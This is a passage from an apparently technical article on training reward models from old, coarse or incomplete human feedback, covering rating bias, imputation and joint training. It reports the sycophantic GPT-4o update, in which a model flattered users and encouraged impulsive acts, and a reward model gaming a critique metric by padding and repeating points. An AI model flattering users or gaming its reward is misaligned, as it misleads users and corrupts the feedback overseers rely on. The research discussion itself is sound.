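Weighting by topic removed only a third of the error because it gives satisfied and dissatisfied users on the same topic the same propensity. The priors did much better. In 50 repetitions with new simulated ratings, the interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide. The estimate was too low in 45 of the 50.

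The test favoured the priors, because the simulation drew satisfied users' rating rates uniformly from between 2% and 12%, and the prior was centred on their average, 7%. Even so, correcting for a bias that isn't there can make the estimate worse. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the raw ratings were off by only 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using a new product's dashboard to set the centres of its priors. A developer would take r₊ as twice the number of thumbs-up per conversation, and r₋/r₊ as thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. This assumes that half of the answers satisfy users. In the first thumbs example, the shortcut gives 3.2% and 1.25, while the true values are 2% and 5. The researchers argue that the wide spread of the priors compensates for such errors, but a true ratio of 5 would be more than two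 standard deviations from the centre, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

Testing on more ratings would not reveal the mistake. A model that did not distinguish between satisfied and dissatisfied users predicted the simulated ratings almost as well as the one with informative priors, yet its estimate of the true approval rate was off by 26 points. Similarly, a reward model can score well on held-out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while learning who leaves ratings instead of what people like.

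The method estimates average quality, and correcting for each topic would not be enough to adapt it to a reward model. The topics group prompts, so all answers to the same prompt would receive the same adjustment and keep their order. To stop flattering answers from scoring above plain ones in the earlier example, the developer would need a separate rating rate for each style.

### Reporting a range when the data cannot decide

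When neither the data nor outside knowledge can settle how missingness depends on the judgement, a developer can use sensitivity analysis to see how much the answer changes with the assumption. For the 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, the observed odds of satisfaction are 0.8. To get the true odds, the developer needs only to multiply 0.8 by the ratio of dissatisfied users' rating rate to satisfied users' rating rate.

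| How many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate | Implied approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 55% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

If the developer considers any ratio from 1.5 to 10 plausible, they can justify only a range from 55% to 89%. They can conclude that most answers are satisfactory, but they can't tell whether a new version with an implied 75% is better or worse.

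The developer can use the same method to check how easily a comparison would reverse. The flattering style had odds of 28/30, or 0.93, against 0.8 for the plain style. Its lead disappears if dissatisfied users' rating rate, divided by satisfied users' rate, is about 17% higher for plain answers than for flattering ones. In the example, this ratio was twice as high for plain answers. A lead that such a small difference can erase doesn't justify rewarding flattery. For the weak preferences, the equivalent threshold was a weight of 2 for strong votes, and the developer can ask whether a higher weight is defensible.

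Sensitivity analysis can also guide training. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems (2025)* describes a method from recommendation research that sets a limit on how far the true propensities can be from the estimated ones. It then trains the model to do as well as possible under the worst propensities within that limit. If the true rates in the thumbs example can be up to twice as high or low as the overall 3.6%, approval is between 22% and 72%, which excludes the correct 80%. With a factor of 3, the range is 15% to 81%, which includes it. A wider limit is more likely to include the true rates, but if it is too wide, training must allow for so many possibilities that the model learns little from the ratings.

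A random survey would narrow these ranges, whereas collecting more thumbs would not. Suppose the developer asks users about 400 randomly chosen answers, 360 reply, and 288 of those are satisfied. Approval among the 400 would then be between 72%, if all 40 who did not reply were dissatisfied, and 82%, if all 40 were satisfied. Sampling error would widen that range by a few points at each end. The developer could also learn from the survey how often satisfied and dissatisfied users normally click, and use those rates to correct later thumbs for as long as the interface and users' habits stay the same.

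For old feedback, it may be too late to do that. Today's users can judge the old answers again, but this doesn't show how likely the original users were to click. Unless the company ran a survey at the time, it can often give only a range.

### Thumbs and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

Adding coarse feedback can also do harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

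In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

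OpenAI released the new version after offline evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The user trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because both measured how much people liked the answers at the time.

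The episode is strong evidence that a coarse signal can cause trouble in a large, deployed system, but weaker evidence about how much of the trouble came from thumbs. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought that changes that had looked beneficial separately might have caused the problem together. It published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. The thumbs were also not outdated labels, so the case does not show that age makes feedback harmful.

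It is also unclear whether correcting for missing ratings would have helped. If flattery made satisfied users more likely to click, propensity weights could in principle have removed that advantage. But if people preferred the flattering answers when they read them, even a rating from every user would have rewarded sycophancy, and the developer would need a different kind of judgement, such as an expert's assessment of whether the answer was accurate and good for the user. A company that wants to add years of old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to newer, more detailed labels should therefore compare reward models trained with and without the old ratings, using tests for flattery and other behaviour that people may approve of in the moment but regret later.

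## Filling in detailed labels on older data

A developer who has years of plain choices but a training method that requires grades can try to predict the missing grades, which statisticians call imputation. This keeps the old items in the training set, but the new labels are only as good as the model that predicts them, and that model has usually been trained on recent feedback.

### From a plain choice to a likely grade

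To impute grades for old pairs of answers, a developer would:

1. train a predictor on recent pairs to estimate the chance of each grade;
2. run the predictor on an old pair;
3. rule out the grades that contradict the old choice, and rescale the other chances so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the predictor gives an old pair a 35% chance of "A slightly better", 21% of "A better", 14% of "A much better" and 30% of some grade in favour of B. The original annotator chose A, which rules out the grades in favour of B. Dividing the other three probabilities by 0.7 gives 50%, 30% and 20%.

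Step 3 is right if the developer wants the grade the original annotator would have given, but too strict if the developer wants the grade people would give today, since some of them would now prefer B. In that case, the old choice should be one of the predictor's inputs, and the developer needs to have some old pairs regraded to learn how often people now prefer B when the original annotator chose A.

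Without regraded pairs, the developer has to assume that earlier annotators felt as strongly about similar answers as recent ones do.

### Why a single value is too certain

Number the three strengths 1, 2 and 3. With chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average strength is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7, and the variance is

0.5 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² + 0.2 × 3² − 1.7² = 0.61.

If a developer fills in 1.7 for every such pair, the variance drops to 0, as if all the annotators had felt equally strongly. Filling in the most likely grade, 1, also reduces the variance to 0 and lowers the average by 0.7.

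For some training losses, filling in the average strength is enough. NVIDIA multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. The expected loss for a pair like this one would then be 1.7 times the ordinary loss, the same as if its strength were filled in as 1.7. Squared error also works, because the average of (r − strength)² is (r − 1.7)² + 0.61, and the constant doesn't affect training.

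Filling in the average grade doesn't work when training treats grades as categories or filters by them. Meta's rule of keeping only the top two grades would keep half of these pairs if annotators had graded them. It would keep all of them if the developer rounded 1.7 to 2, and none if the developer filled in the most likely grade. If the developer drew each grade at random with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the rule would keep about half, which is the right share.

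Even randomly drawn grades make estimates look more certain than they are if the developer treats them as recorded grades. Suppose the chance of each grade comes from 400 regraded pairs, and the developer draws grades for 10,000 others. Treating those draws as recorded grades gives the average strength a standard error of √(0.61/10,000), or 0.008. The real standard error is √(0.61/400), or 0.039, because only the 400 regraded pairs contain information about strength.

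Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed, makes this uncertainty visible. The analyst fills in the data several times, each time with a different plausible version of the predictor and new random draws, then analyses each completed dataset separately and averages the results. The variance of that average is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where m is the number of completed datasets, W is the average variance calculated within them and B is the variance between their results. In the example, W is about 0.00006 and B about 0.0016, so nearly all the uncertainty lies between the datasets, where a single imputation cannot show it. With five datasets, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.044, close to the real one.

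For a reward model, this means training one model on each completed dataset. If the models score an answer differently, its score depends heavily on guessed grades. It takes less compute to train one model on all five versions of each old pair, giving each version a fifth of the usual weight. This gives the right average loss but no measure of uncertainty.

### How the US Census Bureau recoded jobs

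The US Census Bureau revised its list of occupations so thoroughly between 1970 and 1980 that researchers could hardly compare jobs across the two censuses. *Industry and Occupation Imputation* (Weidman, 1989) describes how the Bureau added 1980 codes to its 1970 records. Recoding millions of records by hand would have cost too much, so the Bureau drew a random sample of 127,125 records from the 1970 questionnaires and had them coded again under the 1980 scheme, which gave it a set of old records labeled under both schemes.

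Some old codes matched a single new code and needed no model, while others split into several. Of 202 sampled records with the 1970 industry code for libraries, 189 received the same 1980 code, and the other 13 were divided among three other codes. For codes that split, the Bureau fitted a sequence of logistic regressions. The first estimated the chance that a record had the most common new code rather than any of the others, the next compared the second most common code with those that remained, and so on. The predictors included age, sex, education and hours worked.

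The Bureau then drew five plausible sets of coefficients for each regression and used each set to draw a code. This gave each of about 1.7 million records five versions of its 1980 codes. Clogg, Rubin and colleagues later published the statistical methods in the journal article *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples* (1991).

Several of the Bureau's decisions carry over to feedback. It asked social scientists which characteristics they used most in their research and put those into the regressions, because a characteristic left out of the regressions can't influence the imputed codes. If an imputer of grades doesn't use answer length, a reward model trained on its output will tend to underestimate how much length affects the strength of preferences.

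The regressions also used the original 1970 codes, including mistakes, because the large files contained no corrected codes. A developer should likewise train the imputer on old choices as annotators recorded them, mistakes included. If the double-annotated sample contains only carefully checked choices, the imputer will give too much weight to the unchecked ones.

Rare cases were a problem even with a sample of this size. Each industry regression covered 2,304 combinations of characteristics, and some had as few as four records. The Bureau added a tiny amount of artificial data to every combination because it could not otherwise calculate the estimates. It never imputed a match between an old code and a new one if that match was absent from the sample. Similarly, if none of the regraded answers is dangerous, an imputer has no basis for recognising dangerous ones among the answers that were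 not regraded.

### Imputing the reward for a good critique

People take a long time to write critiques, so critiques are an obvious label to impute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this at Alibaba in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one.

Developers usually train such models by rewarding correct choices. Because there are only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, a person preferred an answer about the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. The model chose the same answer but described both as factually correct and praised the preferred one's structure. The paper says 20–30% of correct choices come with flawed critiques. It reports 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but higher shares for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34%)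 and a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters (44%).

To find flawed critiques during training, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare the main arguments in each critique with those in the human critique from HelpSteer3. This method was right on 86% of 49 hand-checked critiques, compared with only 49% when GPT-5 mini judged them without seeing a human critique. A wrong choice earned a reward of 0, a correct choice earned 1, and a correct choice with a matching critique earned 1 plus a bonus.

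Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. The rest came from twelve other datasets that recorded only which answer was better. For these, a second model called MetaRM, trained on the HelpSteer3 pairs, predicted the reward from the prompt, both answers and the new critique. The recorded labels limited MetaRM's influence, since choosing the wrong answer still earned 0 and choosing the correct one earned at least 1.

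Wang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% accuracy on seven benchmarks, against 61.6% for the same training without the critique-based reward. But the seven scores they list for their model average only 63.4%, while the 61.6% figure matches its listed scores. The gain is probably about 2 percentage points, though it appeared on every benchmark. An older 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork AI, which gives scores without writing critiques, averaged 68.7%. The comparison is loose because it started from a different language model, but it shows that a reward model of this size can do well without critiques.

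A smaller experiment tested the imputation more directly. The researchers split HelpSteer3 at random and ignored the human critiques in one half. They always based the other half's rewards on human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks for two starting models.

| Reward for the half without critiques | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
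| Correct choice only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Choice plus imputed bonus, imputer trained once | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Choice plus imputed bonus, imputer updated throughout | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Imputed reward alone | 55.8% | 61.4% |

The arrangement in the first row did worse than ignoring the critiques in both halves. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent rewards, since the same good critique earned a bonus in one half but not in the other. This result doesn't rule out methods that leave missing labels unfilled but give each kind of label its own loss.

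An imputer trained only once started out about as accurate as one that kept learning, but it got steadily worse as the reward model's critiques changed. Updating the imputer before each training step prevented this decline. A developer who imputes grades for a fixed set of old answers would not have this problem, because those answers don't change.

In the last row, the recorded choice no longer limited the imputed reward. This raised Qwen's score slightly but gave Llama its lowest score, so even a coarse human label can be a valuable check on an imputer.

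A model can also learn to exploit an automatic measure of critique quality. When the researchers rewarded critiques for covering as many of the human critic's points as possible, the model listed too many points. In long training runs with the final measure, the model began repeating the same point, and the researchers had to tell GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

The random split was an easy test for an imputer because both halves had the same kinds of prompts, answers and annotators. The twelve other datasets differed more from HelpSteer3, as old feedback would, but they had no human critiques to check the imputed rewards against.

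### Reward models that label their own training data

A reward model can also predict missing preference labels and then be trained on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained a model on a small labelled set and used it to predict the better answer in many other pairs. They kept the predictions with at least 80% confidence, retrained the model on these and the human labels, and repeated the process.

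An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on a sixteenth of the human labels in a mixture of public datasets scored 68.8 on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-training raised its score to 84.2, close to the 86.2 it reached with all the labels. The pairs added during self-training included no new human judgements, so self-training probably helped the model apply what it had already learned more consistently.

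The confidence threshold would be a problem for grades. In the example with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, no grade reaches the 80% threshold, so self-training would leave the pair out. It would keep only the pairs with the most predictable grades, so whether an old pair stays in the data would again depend on the judgement, this time a predicted one. Self-training also adds the model's confident mistakes to the training data, which can reinforce them.

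A more recent method, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), labels single answers separately for each user. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within one prompt. To make them comparable across prompts, PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls each pair's average score toward zero. For example, a pair scored 101 and 100 and a pair scored 1 and 0 both move toward 0.5 and −0.5. PerSPL then uses each person's choices to convert scores into the probability that this person would approve of an answer, and trains on the confident predictions.

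In a test with real Chatbot Arena users who had each supplied 25 labelled pairs, PerSPL correctly predicted 83.0% of held-out choices, compared with 81.3% for the best competing method. For new users with 12 labelled pairs each, the figures were 81.0% and 78.4%.

Centring the scores treats the average answer to every prompt as equally good, but an old pair may consist of two poor answers and a recent pair of two good ones. If a developer used the centred scores to fill in missing thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the better of two poor answers could easily receive a thumbs-up.

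### Relabelling under human guidance

Skywork AI went further and let language models overrule recorded choices. Liu and colleagues worked in eight rounds and built up about a million pairs before they extended the method to the rest of their 40 million. In each round:

1. They tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked.
2. For each of these pairs, they looked for similar unchecked ones. They took up to eight if the reward model had made a mistake, and fewer the more confident it was in the correct answer.
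3. Several language models judged the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model voted several times, and the team combined the votes.
4. People checked some pairs themselves, and these joined the test set. The machine-labelled pairs went into the training set.

The human checks mattered most. In an experiment on the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Filtering with language models raised the score by 0.9 points more when the models were shown similar human-checked examples.

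Relabelling checks whether the old choice was right, whereas imputation uses it as evidence. Relabelling is useful when many old labels are wrong, and the improvement from reversing discarded labels suggests that many of Skywork's were. But if a language model overrules a person's genuine but unusual preference, the new label hides the disagreement. A developer can guard against this by keeping the original label as well.

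### Correcting the imputer's errors

A developer can train on imputed labels and still correct for the imputer's average error, given a sample of items with both imputed and human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out a general version of this idea. For a training loss ℓ, the corrected loss is

average of ℓ(imputed) over all the imputed items + average of [ℓ(human) − ℓ(imputed)] over the double-annotated sample.

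The second average measures how much the loss changes when human labels replace imputed ones. This correction is zero if the imputer is perfect. If the imputer is poor, the correction is large but still right on average, provided that the sample represents the imputed items. The paper proves that confidence intervals built this way are valid whatever the quality of the predictions, for a broad class of problems with convex losses. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so the proof does not cover it.

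Suppose an imputer predicts an average strength of 1.7 for 10,000 old pairs. People regrade a random 400 of these pairs, and their grades average 1.4, while the imputer's predictions for the same 400 average 1.7. The corrected average is 1.7 + (1.4 − 1.7) = 1.4. The 400 human grades alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of 0.039. If the imputer accounts for half of the variance in people's grades, the correction lowers the standard error to about 0.028, as if the developer had regraded nearly twice as many pairs.

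*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to DPO, using an AI judge's choices as the imputed labels. In its error bound, the number of human labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to how often the judge disagrees with people, so a judge that disagrees on 10% of pairs requires a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%.

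They tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased, for instance toward longer summaries. As a result, the judges agreed with the reliable labels on only 63–67% of pairs. When a fifth of the data had reliable labels, the corrected training performed almost as well as training on reliable labels for all the data. However, the reliable labels for summaries and dialogue came from another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

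The correction can make a large network unstable. If a person chose A and the imputer chose B, the Bradley–Terry version of ℓ(human) − ℓ(imputed) simplifies to r(B) − r(A). This keeps falling as r(A) rises relative to r(B), so a network that memorises such pairs can lower its loss without limit. Xia and colleagues assume bounded scores in their proof, but in practice a developer would have to cap the scores or stop training early.

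Recent items are a poor source for the double-annotated sample, even though they would need no new annotation. They already have human grades, which can be reduced to plain choices to supply the old kind of label. But the imputer was trained on recent items, so its average error on them will be close to zero even if it is badly wrong about old ones.

| Sample used for the correction | Imputer's average | People's average | Corrected average for old pairs |
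|---|---|---|---|
| 400 recent pairs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 400 old pairs | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Xia and colleagues allow the human-labelled answers to come from a different source than the imputed ones, and use weights to correct for the difference. Each pair's weight is the product of two ratios, one per answer, that compare how likely the two sources were to write that answer. If both answers are of a kind that old chatbots wrote ten times as often as recent chatbots did, the pair counts 10 × 10 = 100 times. Like other weighting schemes, this fails if recent chatbots never write such answers or if people now judge the same answers differently.

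When the correction uses only recent pairs, the imputed grades reflect today's standards, regardless of what earlier annotators thought. A developer who then compared average strengths between the two periods might conclude that preferences had not drifted, even though the periods matched only because the imputer had copied the recent pattern onto the old data.

The sample of old pairs to regrade should be random. Most methods of this family assume that the choice of items does not depend on preferences already observed, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out, although some newer ones relax this assumption. A developer who regrades mainly the pairs that look doubtful would therefore need one of the newer methods, or weights based on how likely each pair was to be chosen. A random sample can be fairly small. With an imputer as accurate as the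 one in the example, regrading 100 old pairs would measure its average error to within about 0.06, which is enough to detect an error of 0.3.

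## Training one reward model on several kinds of label

Imputation fills the gaps in old data with predicted labels. A developer can instead leave the gaps empty and train one reward model on old and new labels together, with a different loss for each kind of label. Statisticians call this data fusion, estimating one quantity from datasets collected in different ways. This approach assumes that an old choice and a recent rating are both noisy measurements of the same underlying reward.

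### One old pair and one new pair

A label's likelihood is the probability that the model gives to it. If the errors in different labels are independent, the likelihood of all the labels together is the product of their separate likelihoods. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

loss = sum over old pairs of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + sum over new pairs of (g − d)² / (2V).

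The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the second part, g is the difference between an annotator's ratings of two answers, d is the difference between the model's scores for them, and V is the variance of the errors in g. The squared term comes from assuming that these errors are normally distributed.

Suppose the model scores answer A 0.5 above answer B in an old pair, and the annotator chose A. The model gives that choice a probability of σ(0.5), or 0.62, so the loss is 0.47. Widening the gap lowers the loss at a rate of 0.38 per unit. In a new pair, the model scores C 0.5 above D, but the annotator rated C 4 and D 2, so g is 2. With V = 1, the loss is 1.5²/2, or 1.125, and widening the gap lowers it at a rate of 1.5 per unit, about four times as fast. If the ratings were noisier, with V = 4, the two rates would be almost equal. The loss for the choice keeps falling as the gap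 widens, while the loss for the ratings is lowest at a gap of 2.

The old pair doesn't need a grade, but it still affects the scores of C and D because one network scores all four answers. If A beat B because it was more accurate, training on that choice tends to raise the scores of other accurate answers too.

Viano and colleagues use this sum in one of their extensions of DPO, with βΔ in place of d. A pair that has only a choice or only ratings contributes one term, so the two kinds of label can come from entirely different pairs. Their other method puts the rating gap inside the comparison loss, so it needs a gap for every pair. When they removed the ratings from half of UltraFeedback, the method that uses the sum still did better than DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

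That test adds detailed labels to coarse ones, but a developer with an archive of coarse labels wants to know whether adding them to detailed ones helps. When every pair had ratings, the method also did better on average than one that used only ratings. But the choices in this dataset come from the same GPT-4 scores as the ratings, so they add no new judgements and break the assumption that errors are independent. Old choices and recent ratings fit that assumption better, since different people judged different answers.

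### Treating feedback as a choice

Comparisons and ratings are only two of many kinds of feedback. Reward-rational choice, a framework that Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed in 2020, gives a common formula for many of them. It treats a piece of feedback as one option c that a person picked from a set of options. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, state it as

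P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / [sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every available option c′],

where r(c) is the reward of the outcome that the option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks better outcomes. With two answers to choose from and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. An edit is a choice of the revised answer over the original. When someone stops a robot, they choose a robot standing still over one that carries on.

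To use the formula, the developer must know what else the person could have done. For an optional thumbs-up, the options include not clicking, and leaving out that option brings back the bias of voluntary feedback. Ratings fit the formula less naturally, because someone who gives a 7 out of 10 isn't choosing an outcome they prefer to an 8, so ratings usually need their own formula, such as the squared term above.

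Larian and colleagues also compared how far each kind of feedback narrows down the possible rewards in small simulated tasks with error-free feedback. Demonstrations of the right behaviour narrowed them most when there were five pieces of feedback, but comparisons narrowed them most when feedback of one kind was unlimited, because comparisons can rank any two courses of action. A large archive of comparisons may therefore determine a reward more fully than its simple format suggests, if it covers enough different pairs. Even error-free comparisons don't determine the reward's scale, because doubling every score leaves every comparison the same.

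### Adding comparisons to ratings in simulated tasks

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops. Their method uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one:

1. A network estimates a mean and a variance for the reward of each action.
2. The method draws a possible reward from that distribution.
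3. It calculates how probable this reward makes each label, using a separate formula for each kind of feedback.
4. It adjusts the network to make the labels more probable, with a penalty for moving far from a standard starting distribution.

For ratings, the method learns the boundaries between grades, much as Afsharrad and colleagues did for preferences. The formulas for demonstrations and stops require estimates of long-term value, and another term keeps the rewards consistent with those estimates.

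The researchers tested the method on three grid mazes and three standard control problems. They trained an agent on each learned reward and scored the agent from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (an agent trained on the true reward). Two columns of the table show the effect of adding comparisons to a fixed set of ratings. In the other two, the total number of labels stays the same, so comparisons replace some of the ratings.

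| Task | Ratings | Ratings plus extra comparisons | Ratings, fixed total | Ratings and comparisons, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff maze | 41.1 | 91.9 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Sparse maze | 58.8 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Trap maze | 60.4 | 90.0 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| Acrobot | 99.2 | 84.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 56.6 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 41.2 |

Adding comparisons helped in four tasks and hurt in one. When the total number of labels was fixed, including comparisons helped in two tasks and hurt in three, so much of the benefit came from having more labels. A developer deciding what to collect next should look at the fixed-total results. One who already has the old comparisons should look at the extra-comparison columns, since using those labels requires no further collection. The results are noisy, though. In the cliff maze, training on 64 ratings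 gave a score of 41.1 in one set of runs and 61.6 in another with different tuning.

Joint training did much better than fitting a separate reward model to each kind of feedback and averaging the models. With all four kinds, joint training scored 95.3 in the trap maze and 93.5 in Lunar Lander, while averaging scored 47.3 and 59.9.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, had already found that averaging reward models trained on different kinds of feedback was unreliable. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a reward value for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions, with up to 10,000 items of each. Averaging the six reward models, one for each kind, matched the best single kind of feedback for a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. For a walking robot, Walker2d, averaging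 did no better than the average single kind and sometimes did worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models did not solve the problem.

Different kinds of feedback had different strengths. In Metz and colleagues' tests, descriptions were the most robust to added noise, while ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. In Baur and colleagues' mazes, ratings located the goal but revealed little about the rest of the map. Comparisons covered more of the map but overrated places agents often passed through, and stops marked the dangerous areas. Early experiments by Metz and colleagues suggest that using only some of the six feedback types can work better than using all of them.

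Separately trained models can also score on different scales. If a ratings model scores A two points above B and a comparison model scores B one point above A, their average favours A, perhaps only because the ratings model produces larger numbers.

The simulated labels in both studies came from the same true reward, so the experiments show what joint training can gain when its main assumption holds, but not how often that assumption holds for people.

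### Sharing a network but not a score

A weaker assumption is that old and new labels depend on the same features of an answer, such as its accuracy, without measuring the same reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two output layers, or heads. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The other gives several attribute scores and learns from ratings. If f is the network's internal description of an answer, the loss is

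average of −log σ(w · [f(chosen) − f(rejected)]) + average of ‖W f(answer) − attribute scores‖²,

where w and W are the weights of the two heads. Each head can use its own scale, and the comparisons and ratings can cover different prompts.

The researchers tested whether comparisons improve the attribute head. They trained it with and without comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, and used the average of its attribute scores to choose between answers.

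| Starting model | Attribute data | Comparisons added | RewardBench, without → with | RM-Bench, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

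This is the most direct evidence that coarse labels can help a model that learns from detailed ones. But accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions fell by 1.7 and 4.1 points in the two UltraFeedback settings. Adding the attribute data also helped the comparison head, raising its average on RewardBench by 3.5 to 9.3 points.

Some of the improvement came from the comparison loss, not from new judgements. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues derived comparisons from HelpSteer2's attribute scores. These comparisons added no information to the ratings, but they raised the attribute head's RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8.

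Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the better answer, which is what models learn from comparisons, not how accurately it predicts correctness or coherence. Averaging the attributes also gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. When the researchers used comparisons to learn the weights, the Mistral model trained with HelpSteer2 rose from 79.9 to 89.0 on RewardBench. Developers can therefore use old comparisons to learn how to combine attribute scores, provided people still make the same trade-offs.

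The same idea works when datasets score different attributes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, combine public datasets with 569,000 examples and 19 attributes, only some of which have scores in any one example. Their loss includes a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes have scores:

loss = sum of (mask × squared error) / number of scored attributes.

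If an example has scores for only two attributes, and the squared errors are 0.25 and 1, the loss is their mean, 0.625, and the other 17 attributes have no effect. Without the mask, the zeros filling the empty places would train the model as if the answer had failed on all of them. Dividing by the number of scores gives every example the same weight, whereas adding up likelihoods would give an example with ten scores more influence than one with two.

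In this model, the formula's errors are errors in predicting noise that the researchers added to the scores. To score an answer, the model starts from random numbers and removes the noise in ten steps. It does this 32 times and averages the results. Its average across six benchmark results was 66.2, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, an older reward model trained on the same data from the same starting network. This comparison tests the diffusion design more than the mask.

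Another experiment is more informative about combining partly labelled data. A model trained on 284,000 examples from the whole mixture scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, while one trained on 240,000 UltraFeedback examples with five attributes scored 54.6. The mixture also had more varied prompts, so the extra attributes may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on 273,000 plain comparisons. It averaged 65.8, slightly more than the 65.1 for the model trained on 284,000 examples with attribute scores, so coarse labels were about as useful as detailed ones at this size. No model in the study was trained on both kinds of label with the joint loss.

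### Different units and different amounts of noise

Joint training can give wrong predictions even when both kinds of label favor the same answer. Suppose that, for one kind of pair, people choose the better answer 73% of the time, which implies a score difference of 1, and recent annotators rate it 2 points higher on average. If a developer has 100,000 old choices and 10,000 rating gaps and sets V = 1, the joint loss is lowest at a score difference of about 1.36. The model then predicts that 80% of people will choose the better answer, when 73% do, and that its rating will be 1.36 points higher, when the average gap is 2. With 10,000 choices and 100,000 rating gaps, the fitted difference would be 1.99, so the result depends on the relative sizes of the two datasets.

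The two datasets conflict only because a rating point and a unit of Bradley–Terry score are different sizes. The developer can fix this by adding a scale term s, which changes the rating loss to (g − s × d)² / (2V). A score difference of 1 and a scale of 2 then fit both datasets, however large each one is. Inconsistent rewards may have caused a similar problem in Alibaba's critique experiment.

Noise can also differ between older and more recent labels. If earlier annotators chose the better answer only 62% of the time, the developer can model their choices as σ(0.5 × d) and recent choices as σ(d), where d is the score difference and the multiplier on d is called β. A score difference of 1 then fits both groups. The lower β also reduces the influence of the old labels, because the information that one choice gives about d is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of that choice. At d = 1,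 an old choice provides about 0.06 and a recent one about 0.20. The developer has to fix β at 1 for one group, because halving every β and doubling every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A low β doesn't necessarily mean that earlier annotators were careless, since they may have cared less about the difference between the answers.

Setting these terms wrongly can hurt performance. Baur and colleagues generated almost random comparisons but told their method that they were reliable. With all four kinds of feedback in use, this lowered the score in the cliff maze only from 100 to 90. When they did the same with demonstrations, the score fell to 38, although only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration. A small source of feedback can therefore outweigh a large one if the developer trusts it too much.

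Choosing V raises the same problem for ratings. Viano and colleagues tried five values on one language model and kept the best for two others, so their V was more a tuned weight than a measurement of noise. A developer can estimate V from the data by adding ½ log V to each rating's loss, which keeps V from growing to infinity. The errors used for this estimate should come from ratings outside the training set, because ratings that a large network has memorised will look almost free of noise.

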